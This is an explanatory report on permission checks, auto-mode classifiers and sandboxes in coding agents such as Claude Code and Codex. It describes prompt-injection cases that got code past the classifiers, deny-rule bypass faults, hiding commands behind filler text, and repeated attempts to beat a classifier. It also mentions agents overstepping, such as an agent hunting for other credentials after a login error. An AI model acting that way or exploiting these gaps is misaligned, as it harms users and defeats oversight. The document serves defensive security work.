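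A useful refusal includes guidance on how to continue. In October 2026, Anthropic replaced a prompt about dangerous deletions with an immediate denial and a hint for rewriting the command. The change applies in `bypassPermissions` mode in the desktop app and VS Code, and its stated purpose is to keep unattended sessions going.

Failures outside the command check can do more damage because they affect every command at once. Before version 2.1.98, a permission rule whose name matched a built-in JavaScript property caused Claude Code to ignore the whole settings file. Until 2.1.101, an unrecognized hook event name had the same effect. One such name could therefore disable all the deny rules in a team's settings file. In its entry for the first fault, Anthropic wrote "silently ignored". "Silently" is more accurate here than in Adversa's report, because no prompt told the user that the check was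 incomplete.

Some settings let an organization make Claude Code fail closed. One causes it to exit if the sandbox can't start, instead of running commands without the sandbox. Another, added in 2.1.92, stops Claude Code from starting until it has fetched the organization's current settings. Developers who build on Claude Code can also use an option, which Anthropic added in November, to block the action when a hook callback fails. All of these can interrupt legitimate work. For example, if the settings server goes down, nobody with the second setting can start a session.

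### Three possible repairs

Adversa AI proposed three fixes for the 50-subcommand limit. All three would have blocked `curl` in its test, but they handle long builds differently and leave different weaknesses.

| Repair | A long line containing a forbidden command | A legitimate 60-part build | What remains weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny everything above the limit | Refused | Refused until the agent splits it | The agent may move the commands into a script |
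| Check deny rules just before the early exit | Refused | Prompts the user | Any other early exit needs the same check |
| Run all cheap checks first and limit only the costly ones | Refused | Prompts the user | The costly checks still don't cover the longest lines |

The first repair changes a single line of code, so it makes sense as an emergency fix. If it were made permanent, it would block long commands that no rule forbids, even if a developer was present and willing to read them.

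The second approach, which Anthropic had already written into its newer parser, adds the deny check at the point where the program stops analyzing a long command. This solves the reported problem, but programmers must remember to add the check wherever the code can return an answer early. A later speed improvement could add another early exit without the check and bring the flaw back.

Adversa prefers the third repair, and it is the best of the three for long-term use. If the program compares every subcommand with the deny rules before any slow analysis, no shortcut in that analysis can skip the rules. The interface also stays responsive, because the program limits only the slow analysis.

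The repairs ensure that the harness applies a deny rule no matter how long the line is, but they don't make the rule better at recognizing an unusual form of a command.

### Short commands also lost their denials

Short commands could also turn a denial into a prompt, according to the changelog for the following weeks. In version 2.1.98, released on April 9, Anthropic fixed a fault in which Bash deny rules became prompts for piped commands that included `cd`, the command for changing folders. A pipe passes one program's output to another. Developers often combine pipes with `cd`, and the resulting line can have as few as three parts.

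Version 2.1.101, released the next day, fixed a similar fault involving hooks. If a hook that ran before a tool call returned "ask", that result overrode a matching deny rule. A team that added such a hook to get more oversight of ordinary commands would have weakened its rules against the most dangerous ones.

Other entries from the same month concern hooks that never ran or whose answers didn't take effect:

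- Before 2.1.89, a hook set to run only for certain commands could miss them inside a compound command. A hook meant to review `git push` might not run if another command came first.
- Before 2.1.90, some hooks that tried to block a call failed to do so, because they produced structured output and a blocking exit code together.
- Before 2.1.110, a hook could change a command during the approval step, and Claude Code didn't compare the changed version with the deny rules.

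These faults had different triggers, and the changelog doesn't show whether they had a common cause in the code, but their results were similar. Several components of Claude Code can return a decision on a command, and a weaker decision from one of them could replace or prevent a denial. The 50-subcommand limit was another example, and removing it would have fixed only that fault.

A more robust design collects the results of every check and applies the strictest. A deny rule would then override a parser failure or an "ask" from a hook or length limit, regardless of which came first. Codex already combines its rules this way, and the April fixes brought Claude Code closer to doing the same with its rules and hooks.

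Similar repairs continued through the year. Morph lists a September fix for `bypassPermissions` mode, where a subshell (a group of commands that runs in its own shell process) hid a dangerous deletion. In November, Anthropic changed Claude Code to refuse a command, rather than ask, when an ask rule names that exact command and a broader deny rule also covers it. A team that relies on denials should therefore repeat its tests after updates, using short compound commands and its own hooks as well as very long lines.

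### How much of a command the user can see

When the harness passes a decision to a person, the important limit is how much text fits on the screen. A line of 51 build steps, at about 40 characters each, is around 2,000 characters long. It fills at least 25 rows of a terminal 80 characters wide, and a traditional terminal window has 24 rows. A command just under the 10,000-character limit would fill about 125.

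The number of subcommands is a poor guide to how much screen space a command takes up. A single command that writes a long configuration file can fill several screens, while Adversa's 51 subcommands would have fitted in a few rows. A limit on either subcommands or screen space therefore does little to control the other.

An attacker can also fill the screen with text that isn't part of the command. The blog Rentier Digital describes an attack in which a planted issue makes the agent produce so much reassuring text that the command moves out of view. The developer sees a sentence about a security review and chooses "Yes". The blog reports second-hand that researchers demonstrated this on Claude Code and on Copilot in VS Code, and that Anthropic didn't consider it a vulnerability because users are responsible for scrolling through and reading prompts.

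If Anthropic did say this, it fairly describes what an approval prompt requires, but people who approve many commands a day are unlikely to scroll through each one. A harness can help them more by keeping the command in a fixed place beside the buttons, away from text the model wrote, and by withholding the approval button until the user has seen the whole command.

Anthropic has made several changes of this kind to Claude Code. Since version 2.1.113, the transcript has shown the full text of a multi-line command that begins with a comment, which Anthropic says closed a way to mislead users about what was running. In 2.1.85, Anthropic added a warning to scroll and review when a link opens Claude Code with a long prompt already filled in. According to its permissions guide, a permission prompt offers to save a rule only if it can show everything the rule would allow. A user who approves a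 compound command can save at most five rules, so approving a 60-part build doesn't permanently approve all its parts.

The strictest change came on October 30, 2026, and applies to calls that Claude Code has already blocked. Users can review recent blocks and approve a call after all, but they can no longer approve one they can't read in full, including when the terminal is too short to show it. The entry covers only the list of recent blocks, so ordinary permission prompts may not work the same way. If Anthropic extended the rule to those prompts, developers with small windows would sometimes have to enlarge the window or ask the agent for a shorter command.

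Since version 2.1.105, Claude Code has truncated long single-line file writes, such as compressed data files, which used to fill many screens. The shorter view can be clearer, and few people would have read the full text, but a user who approves a write based on it is trusting the part they can't see. For such files, it is safer to limit where the agent can write and to review the finished file with a tool that can search it.

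### Long sessions

A long session can cause problems even if each command is short. The action classifier in auto mode uses a transcript of the session to judge whether an action fits what the user asked for. According to Finisky's *Inside Claude Code's YOLO Classifier*, a post on a personal blog, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations. This excludes persuasive text the agent may have written and shortens the transcript. But the transcript still grows, and a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window.

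When the transcript exceeded the classifier's context window, Claude Code used to ask the user for permission before the main agent could start a subagent, a second agent that handles part of the task. This was inconvenient, but it didn't let the call through unreviewed. Anthropic fixed the behavior in version 2.1.108, released on April 14, but the changelog entry doesn't describe what replaced the prompt. Claude Code might now shorten the transcript, block the call or allow it, and each has a different effect on security.

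Finisky reports that the classifier blocks an action if its answer is malformed, the request fails or time runs out, but that an overlong transcript led to a prompt instead. Blocking in that case too would be safer, although an attacker who can make a session very long could then stop the agent from working. For most teams, that is a smaller loss than running an unreviewed command.

Since November, Anthropic has also changed what Claude Code does when the server-side classifier can't check a call. If telemetry or feature flags are turned off, Claude Code now asks the user about the call or denies it, instead of falling back on a built-in classifier. Similarly, if a cloud session moves to another machine and can't keep all its deny and ask rules, Claude Code drops the permissions granted during that session. This keeps old permissions from staying in force without the restrictions that went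 with them, though the user may have to approve some actions again.

Instructions given in conversation are less durable. A developer may tell the agent early on not to push any code, and in auto mode the classifier is supposed to enforce that. Before version 2.1.90 it didn't always do so, even when the instruction was explicit. When a session outgrows the model's context window, Claude Code replaces earlier messages with a summary, which may omit the instruction. A deny rule for `git push` stays in the settings throughout the session, so it is a better way to set an important restriction.

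These records show that some safeguards stopped working as intended when a session became long. They don't measure whether the model itself becomes more likely to follow a planted instruction after hours of work. The injection rates in Anthropic's system cards don't measure this either, because they are compared by number of attempts, not by how much text is already in the session. A rate measured in short tests may not hold for an agent that runs all day.

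Long sessions increase the risk because the agent reads more outside text, and a planted sentence can stay in its context after the task that brought it in is finished. If the developer then asks for something that needs a credential, the agent has both the planted sentence and the credential in the same session. Starting a new session before that task removes the old text, unless it has been written to a file that the harness loads automatically.

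## Choosing who approves each action

People who approve an agent's commands tend to catch fewer dangerous ones as a session gets longer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that testers in an experiment blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after answering 50 or more prompts. Instead of asking a person, a team can have a classifier decide whether to approve each action, or let every action run unless a rule forbids it.

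### How people answer prompts

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic, but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, since most prompts probably concern harmless commands. Plans in ordinary language are also easier to judge than shell commands, and users reject some plans for reasons unrelated to safety. Still, the difference suggests that people pay more attention to one substantial question than to dozens of small ones.

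Users become habituated to approval prompts. With each harmless prompt, they learn that "Yes" is the right answer, so by the time a dangerous command appears, they choose it automatically.

People also turn off approval prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had used `bypassPermissions` mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a Bash command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in `bypassPermissions`. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes similar behavior inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of Codex users had allowed every command that begins with `python`. Such a rule lets the agent run almost any program it can write. A policy that asks for approval too often can therefore result in less review than a more lenient one.

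### Commands people can't see or judge

Even an attentive person can judge an action only by what the screen shows. Before Anthropic fixed the display in version 2.1.113, Claude Code's transcript could show a comment describing a routine check at the start of a multi-line command but leave out some of the lines below it.

The changelog entry mentions only the transcript (the record of the session), not the permission prompt, so the fault may have misled people checking the agent's earlier work more than people deciding whether to approve an action. The same release fixed a fault that let some commands run outside the sandbox without asking the user for approval.

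Displaying the full text of a command doesn't help someone who can't interpret it. Trębacz and colleagues list both fatigue and lack of expertise as reasons people approve commands they don't understand. A web developer may not know what an option in a database tool does, and even an expert can't tell from `npm test` what the project's test script contains.

### People against the classifier

The comparison between people and the classifier comes from the same experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

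The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers rejected only six that auto mode had allowed. Both blocked 137 commands and both missed 110. Adding these testers' decisions to auto mode's would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943, though people who saw fewer prompts might have read them more carefully.

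Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for this experiment. That is a serious omission, because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic separately measured false alarms on its own employees' ordinary work, but that result can't show how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the testers' sessions.

The testers also had no code or credentials of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work, though knowing they were being evaluated should have made them more careful. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, but it published the counts and most of the design. The experiment is good evidence that people who click through routine prompts catch very little, but weaker evidence about an engineer reviewing a single change to a production system.

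Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions. But Anthropic advises people to review production changes themselves, so the manual sessions may have included more work where such harm was possible. The gap also appeared at lower levels of severity, so this difference in work is less likely to explain the whole gap.

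### How auto mode decides

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations. Claude Code also withholds tool results from the classifier because planted text usually arrives in them, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address. The classifier's input excludes that file but includes the command that would send the passwords, and the classifier can detect that the user never asked for this.

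Anthropic tested the classifier with different inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, in which an agent trying to help goes beyond what the user would approve. When shown only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some actions that users had plainly requested.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information before deciding. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. Adding the second stage also let more dangerous actions through, raising the miss rate on 52 real overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%.

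By default, the classifier blocks production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage, sending sensitive data to outside services, and force pushes, which overwrite history on the server. It also blocks less obviously risky actions, such as disabling a test of a login system. When one of Anthropic's agents ran into a login error, it searched the computer for other credentials. The classifier is meant to block such searches, because the user may have stored those credentials for a different purpose.

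A vague request doesn't count as permission. "Clean up old branches" doesn't authorize deleting branches from the server. According to Anthropic, even "you can force-push" isn't specific enough, because the user has to name the branch. In most of the cases Anthropic examined where the classifier wrongly allowed an action, it had detected the danger but mistaken something the user said for authorization. In auto mode, no user request can override the built-in rule against data exfiltration.

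The defaults can change. Anthropic's engineering post lists pushing directly to the main branch among the blocked actions, but the current documentation lists it as allowed. The classifier still checks what a push contains. A team that wants a person to approve each push can add an ask rule, which produces a prompt even in auto mode.

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code starts asking the user for approval again. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. In a `claude -p` run, there may be nobody to ask. The engineering post says Claude Code ends such a run, but the current documentation says Claude Code refuses the action and lets the agent continue.

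An unattended agent under an attacker's influence can therefore keep trying. If the classifier has a 17% miss rate and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 43% in three attempts and 84% in ten. Similar attempts will often get the same answer, so the actual chances may be lower.

### Sending every shell command to the classifier

Even in auto mode, a command that matches a narrow allow rule skips the classifier. Anthropic warns that such a rule can allow a destructive option or script path that the rule's author didn't anticipate.

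NewReleases' *anthropics/claude-code v2.1.193* lists a new setting called `autoMode.classifyAllShell`. It suspends all allow rules for Bash and PowerShell while auto mode is on, so the classifier reviews every shell command that a deny or ask rule hasn't already settled. The exception is the deletion of critical folders, which Claude Code handles separately. With the setting on, the classifier would also review commands that use the text-processing program Chen and Lin found missing from Claude Code's built-in list, even if a user had written an allow rule for it.

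This delays each command that an allow rule would have approved immediately, and on some plans it adds a charge. It still seems worthwhile for an agent that reads issues or web pages written by strangers. A developer who works only on their own code, and whose allow rules cover a few test commands, gains less from it.

### Auto-review in Codex

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, a person would have had to answer all 720 requests.

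Unlike Claude Code's classifier, the Codex reviewer sees tool outputs and the messages the agent has shown the user, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. It can also look up missing information, though OpenAI says it rarely does. Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can then approve one denied action for a single retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse.

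In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections in three categories, including theft of secrets. Adding destructive deletions and data tampering lowered the denial rate for injections to 90.2%, although OpenAI's researchers often agreed that the missed cases were too minor to block. The reviewer also approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. The remaining 0.9% is a rough upper estimate of its false-alarm rate, since some users may have approved requests they should have refused.

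Anthropic paid a third party, Trajectory Labs, to compare the two products on 72 injection scenarios, each run ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This shows little about the classifier, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even in `bypassPermissions` mode.

The results for Codex are more informative. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of about two-thirds. Part of that reduction comes from the sandbox, which full access turns off. OpenAI has released a new version of Auto-review since the test, which might give a different result.

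### When the agent and the classifier are misled together

In July 2026 the AI Now Institute got injected code to run despite the classifiers in Claude Code and Codex, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*. In August the security researcher Johann Rehberger also got his code to run in Claude Code's auto mode, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*.

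AI Now reported its findings to both companies, although the report fell outside the scope of their disclosure policies. Infosecurity Magazine quotes no reply from either. Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed. He paraphrases the company as calling it a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee. OpenAI's documentation describes Auto-review in similar terms.

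Anthropic's reply is consistent with its documentation, where it warns that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety. But someone who had read only the August announcement, which reported no successful attacks in 720 attempts on each model, could reasonably have expected stronger protection. Rehberger ran each of his three variants only five times, so his success rates of 60 to 80% are rough, but they still show that a determined attacker can succeed repeatedly.

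Both findings raise the question of how much context the agent and the classifier should share. The Codex reviewer reads tool outputs, so text that misleads the agent may mislead the reviewer too. Claude Code's classifier doesn't read them, so text planted there can't reach it directly, but it also can't see what is in a file unless the agent wrote it with a tool call. If the agent runs a script that came with the project, the classifier may see only a command that seems to fit the user's request. AI Now's results against both products suggest that neither design solves the problem.

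Claude Code's classifier shares one source with the agent, the project's CLAUDE.md file. Anthropic doesn't let a project's settings files change the classifier's rules, because a malicious repository could use them to get harmful actions approved. But such a repository can also include a CLAUDE.md file. A CLAUDE.md line against force pushes makes both models more careful, but a false description of the project's scripts could mislead both. Reviewing instruction files from outsiders therefore protects the classifier as well as the agent.

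Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, accepts a reader's point that Rehberger's agent never followed a planted instruction. It ran the code as part of its own work because its environment was misleading. Training a model to ignore instructions from strangers may do little to prevent this, and a filter that looks for such instructions may find nothing.

In a few of Rehberger's runs, Claude detected the compromise and tried to stop the malicious process, but auto mode blocked the command. The evidence was probably in tool results, which the classifier doesn't receive, so its input may have shown only an agent trying to end a process the user had never mentioned.

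Anthropic says that getting past both the injection scan and the classifier is much harder than getting past either alone. That is likely true for many attacks, but multiplying the two failure rates gives the combined risk only if the failures are independent. Suppose an injection misleads the agent 1% of the time and the classifier misses 5.7% of harmful actions overall. If the failures were independent, the attack would succeed 0.057% of the time. If whatever misled the agent always misled the classifier too, the attack would succeed 1% of the time, as if there were no classifier.

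AI Now's researchers think the weakness is architectural and expect other coding agents to share it. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI told Infosecurity Magazine that he agrees a model update won't fix it, but he doesn't think it rules out using AI agents for security work. He blames setups in which one process reads untrusted data, runs commands and can reach sensitive systems, with only a classifier as protection. His view is more useful to teams because they can separate those abilities now.

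### A thousand actions

The table applies the published rates to 1,000 actions that need approval. It assumes that ten are dangerous and 990 are harmless. Ten is an invented figure, and the real number is probably lower in most projects.

| Who approves | Dangerous actions that run | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 0 |
| A person, at the testers' average rate | 8.6 | Not measured |
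| Claude Code, first stage only | 0.7 | 84 |
| Claude Code, both stages | 1.7 | 4 |
| Codex Auto-review | 1.0 | Up to 9 |

The person would also have to answer 1,000 prompts. The first stage of Claude Code's classifier would miss the fewest dangerous actions, but it would interrupt harmless work 84 times. Users would probably start approving those actions without reading them. Adding the second stage would prevent 80 of these interruptions but let through about one more dangerous action.

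The rows aren't precise enough to rank the two products. OpenAI measured misses on synthetic actions, while Anthropic's 17% comes from only 52 real ones, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also measured a 5.7% miss rate on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. At that rate, 0.6 of the ten actions would get through instead of 1.7. Anthropic's tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier, but the default is now Sonnet 5, and Anthropic has changed the rules.

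The likelihood that a block is correct also depends on how many actions are dangerous. If ten in 1,000 were dangerous, Claude Code would block about 12 actions, eight of them correctly. If only one in 1,000 were dangerous, it would block about five, and four of those would be false alarms. A developer who saw mostly false alarms might learn to override the classifier as automatically as others approve prompts.

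The number of actions a classifier blocks can't show that it is working, because some of them may be harmless. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of sessions in one team at the software company Gusto included a denial, and presents this as evidence that the classifier works. But if a classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one denial. The team would have to read the denied commands to find out how many were dangerous.

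### Which tasks suit each choice

For everyday development, a classifier is a better default than having a person approve every command. It misses fewer dangerous actions than people clicking through prompts, and fatigue doesn't affect it. It also suits long tasks with a measurable goal and results that someone will review later. Vorwerck describes engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who leave agents running overnight to improve test scores and review the proposed changes in the morning. The engineers also block particularly dangerous commands in their settings.

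A person should approve actions that are hard to undo, such as a production deployment, a database migration or a change to cloud permissions. Anthropic recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. An engineer at Gusto leaves auto mode for this work and checks each tool call by hand. Messages to other people are also good candidates for human approval, since nobody can take back an email after someone has read it. An engineer at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, configured auto mode so that it doesn't approve such messages.

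Anthropic chose which customers to feature in these examples, but the division makes sense. A team can use ask rules for the few actions that need a person and leave the rest to the classifier. The reviewer then gets a handful of prompts a day instead of hundreds and has time to read each one. Having the reviewer approve the agent's plan before work begins also helps, since users seem to examine plans more closely than individual commands.

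Nobody needs to approve actions in an isolated environment that contains no credentials or valuable data and that the team can delete afterwards. `bypassPermissions`, which skips permission checks, is a good setting for trying out an unfamiliar project in such an environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* advises against skipping the checks anywhere else.

A pipeline job also has nobody to answer approval prompts. If the job does a simple task, such as labeling new issues, a fixed list of approved commands is safer than a classifier. A stranger who keeps opening issues might eventually get the classifier to approve a harmful command, but nothing written in an issue can change which commands are on the list.

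## Limiting the damage of a successful injection

A fixed list of commands suits a job that only labels issues, but most coding agents need a shell. Sooner or later an injected command may get past the model, the permission rules and the approver, and it then has all the access of the process that runs it. A team that plans for this can set up five controls, roughly in this order:

1. Give the agent a disposable workspace, such as a fresh copy of the project in a container that the team deletes afterwards. Anything an injected command leaves there to run later disappears too.
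2. Limit which files its commands can read and write.
3. Limit which sites they can reach.
4. Supply only the credentials the task needs, each with a short life and a narrow scope.
5. Have a person review the agent's changes before anyone merges or publishes them.

The workspace comes first because it removes most of what an attacker could take or damage. The other controls deal with the access the task still requires.

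### Limits that don't depend on the command's wording

A permission rule examines the text of a command before the shell runs it, while a sandbox restricts what the command can do as it runs. A program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or a network connection, and the kernel refuses any request outside the limits set for that process. By then the shell has already replaced the variables and expanded the wildcards, so rewording the command doesn't help an attacker. The limits also apply to every program the command starts, such as a planted script run by `npm test`.

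Claude Code and Codex both sandbox commands with Seatbelt, which is built into macOS, and with bubblewrap on Linux. According to Anthropic, a sandboxed command on Linux runs in its own network with no outside connection, and can reach approved sites only through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox and forwards its connections. The setup script in Mozilla's demonstration relied on a DNS record, so it would probably have failed in this sandbox, which blocks direct DNS lookups to the outside.

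A container gives its processes a separate file system. The developer's home folder isn't in it unless someone mounts it, so no rule is needed to protect the folder. But a container shares the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw could let a process escape. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* recommends a virtual machine, which has its own kernel, for teams that need the strongest separation. Some conveniences undo a container's isolation. For example, a process that can reach Docker's control socket effectively controls the host.

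Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. The file tools, tool servers and hooks run outside it, so a sandbox setting that blocks reading a file doesn't stop the agent's own Read tool. Running the whole program in a container or virtual machine covers these too, so Anthropic considers the built-in sandbox insufficient for fully unattended runs.

### Default settings and how to switch them off

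The Codex sandbox is on by default, while Claude Code users have to turn theirs on. The table is based on Anthropic's guide as of October 2026 and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of June 2026.

| | Claude Code | Codex on a developer's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox by default | Off; `/sandbox` turns it on | On |
| Where sandboxed commands can write | Project folder, a temporary folder, and folders the user adds | Workspace, which includes temporary folders |
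| What they can read | Nearly the whole computer, including credential files | OpenAI names no default limit on reading |
| Network | Each new site needs approval | Off |
| Native Windows | No sandbox | Has its own sandbox |
| Settings that remove isolation | `excludedCommands` for chosen commands; `filesystem.disabled` for all file limits | `danger-full-access`, or `--yolo`, which also removes approvals |

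OpenClaw, the open-source agent that the unauthorized Cline release installed, can run its tool calls in a separate Docker container for each session, but users have to turn this on. OpenHands and SWE-agent use containers unless the user turns them off. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, by the security vendor Sophos, quotes OpenClaw's documentation as calling its container "not a perfect security boundary".

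Claude Code can also run commands outside the sandbox even if nobody has turned the sandbox off. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may retry it outside. In Manual mode the user normally gets a prompt first, but an allow rule that matches the command also approves the retry, so a rule written to reduce prompts can remove the command's isolation. If a missing package prevents the sandbox from starting, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed by default.

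The risk is greatest when someone combines the built-in sandbox with `bypassPermissions`. In that mode, commands can be retried outside the sandbox without approval, and sandboxed commands can reach any site that the settings don't explicitly deny. A developer who turned on the sandbox to make this mode safe would get much less protection than they expected.

Three settings close most of these gaps. `allowUnsandboxedCommands: false` turns off the retry, `failIfUnavailable` makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start, and `strictAllowlist` blocks every site that isn't on the list. When an administrator sets the first one centrally, Claude Code also ignores any repository settings that would loosen the sandbox. Developers then need approved exceptions for tools such as Docker, which doesn't work inside the sandbox, and Claude Code won't start on native Windows.

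Sandbox exceptions need care because an excluded command runs with the developer's full access. For example, if a team excludes `docker compose`, the agent can edit the project's compose file and then have Docker run it outside the sandbox.

### Why an allowed site can still leak data

File limits and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that a compromised agent without file limits could easily escape the sandbox and gain network access. Without network limits, it could send out sensitive files such as SSH keys, which give access to servers and code repositories.

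A team that adds `github.com` to its list of allowed sites so that the agent can fetch code also allows every repository there, including any an attacker owns. The proxy can't tell the repositories apart because they share a hostname. Claude Code's proxy also accepts the hostname a command supplies and, by default, doesn't decrypt the connection to check it. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to use this to reach sites that aren't on the list. A company can run its own proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic, but it then has to install a certificate in every sandbox and maintain the inspection rules.

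In Codex, setting `network_access` to true gives commands unrestricted access to the internet. To restrict them to listed sites, users also have to turn on a separate feature, `network_proxy`. OpenAI lets its own Codex agents reach expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

Installing packages is the most common reason to allow network access. The cloud version of Codex installs the listed packages in a setup phase with network access, and then the agent works offline. If the agent later needs another package, it can't download it. During setup, a malicious package's install script could run while the environment's secrets are still available. Those secrets should therefore have narrow permissions too. For example, a token could be limited to downloading the company's private packages.

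On a laptop, a team can get a similar result by allowing connections only to a company mirror that serves packages and accepts no uploads. Someone has to maintain the mirror, and developers have to wait when they need a package it lacks.

### Credentials that are useless elsewhere

Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to protect. A team can list the files and environment variables that sandboxed commands must not read, but any it forgets stay readable. A broader setting, `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`, blocks most of the home folder, though some tools may then fail to find their own configuration.

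Some commands need a credential to work. Claude Code can give such a command a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real value only in requests to approved sites. If an injected command sends the placeholder anywhere else, the attacker gets a worthless string. The feature needs an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt traffic, and on macOS it can hide environment variables but not files. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, a proxy keeps the user's GitHub token outside the virtual machine and issues limited credentials for use inside it.

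A placeholder prevents an injected command from stealing the token but not from misusing it. While the command runs, the proxy will authenticate its requests to an approved site just as it authenticates the developer's. Only the token's scope limits what those requests can do. For example, a token with read-only access to a single repository can't be used to delete it.

Short-lived tokens limit how long an attacker can use a stolen one. If the forgotten token that Cline's attacker used had lasted only an hour, it would have expired long before the attack. However, short-lived tokens require a system to issue them, and long tasks fail when a token expires before they finish.

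### Reviewing what leaves the workspace

No sandbox can stop an injected instruction from changing the project's code, because changing code is the agent's job. The change can then leave the workspace in an ordinary pull request, as it did in NVIDIA's test with the five-minute delay.

The reviewer should read the diff before running anything. Running `npm test` on the reviewer's laptop executes the agent's version of the test script outside the sandbox, with the reviewer's credentials. Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to some files that run automatically, such as Git hooks, shell startup files and editor settings in the project folder. It can't treat build and test scripts the same way, because agents often have good reason to edit them.

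A rule on the server should require a person to review every change, and the agent's own credential shouldn't allow it to approve changes. Review takes people's time, and it works better on small changes because a reviewer is more likely to notice an unexplained network call in 20 lines than a subtle flaw in 2,000.

### The same injection in three settings

Suppose an agent working on a company's private web shop reads a planted page and runs an injected program. The program sends every file it can read to the attacker's server. It also adds a line to the project's build script and installs a second program that starts whenever the developer logs in.

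The table compares a laptop where the agent has full access, a sandbox with Claude Code's default file limits but access to every site, and a disposable container. The container holds a copy of the project and no secrets, and can reach only the model's service.

| | Laptop, full access | Sandbox, open network | Disposable container |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | SSH keys and cloud credentials stolen | The same, unless the team blocked reading them | None there to steal |
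| Source code | This project and any others on the laptop stolen | The same | Nothing sent |
| Program that starts at login | Installed | Blocked | Deleted with the container |
| Build script | Changed | Changed | Changed in the copy; reaches the project only if a reviewer accepts it |
| Cost of protection | None | Exceptions for tools that don't work inside | Setup work, no tests against real services, no new packages during the task |

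The sandbox with an open network stops the attacker from installing a program on the laptop, but not from stealing credentials and using them from another computer. The company still has to replace every credential the command could read. Blocking those reads would protect the credentials, but the attacker could still steal the source code.

If the container had an open network, the attacker would get the shop's private code but no credentials. For an open-source project, that would be a small loss, so a team might accept the risk to let the agent install packages.

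Keeping secrets out of the container includes keeping out the API key used to pay for the model. OpenAI warns that when Codex runs with full access in a development container, a malicious project can steal anything inside, including Codex's own credentials. The team can keep the key in a proxy outside the container, or use a key with a low spending limit and revoke it afterwards.

### Meta's Rule of Two

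The container limits the loss because it removes one of the three conditions that make an injection costly. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns those conditions into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

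If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't work without supervision. Meta based the rule partly on Willison's "lethal trifecta", whose third element is only external communication. Meta's version adds changes of state, so it also covers an injection that deletes a database without sending anything out.

Meta's coding example excludes untrustworthy inputs because its hypothetical agent can change production systems. A filter admits only data from trusted authors, and people can restore anything it wrongly excludes. This is practical for a company that knows who wrote each of its files, but much harder for a project built on outside packages, because strangers also write the packages' documentation and error messages.

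An agent can also change its properties during a session. It might search the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal data. A coding agent should also lose write access to anything important at that point, because any planted text from the web search is still in the agent's context.

The exception for supervised agents is the weakest part of the rule. Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved the dangerous command. The rule works best when a team removes one of the agent's abilities instead of relying on another approval prompt.

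### Two models and CaMeL

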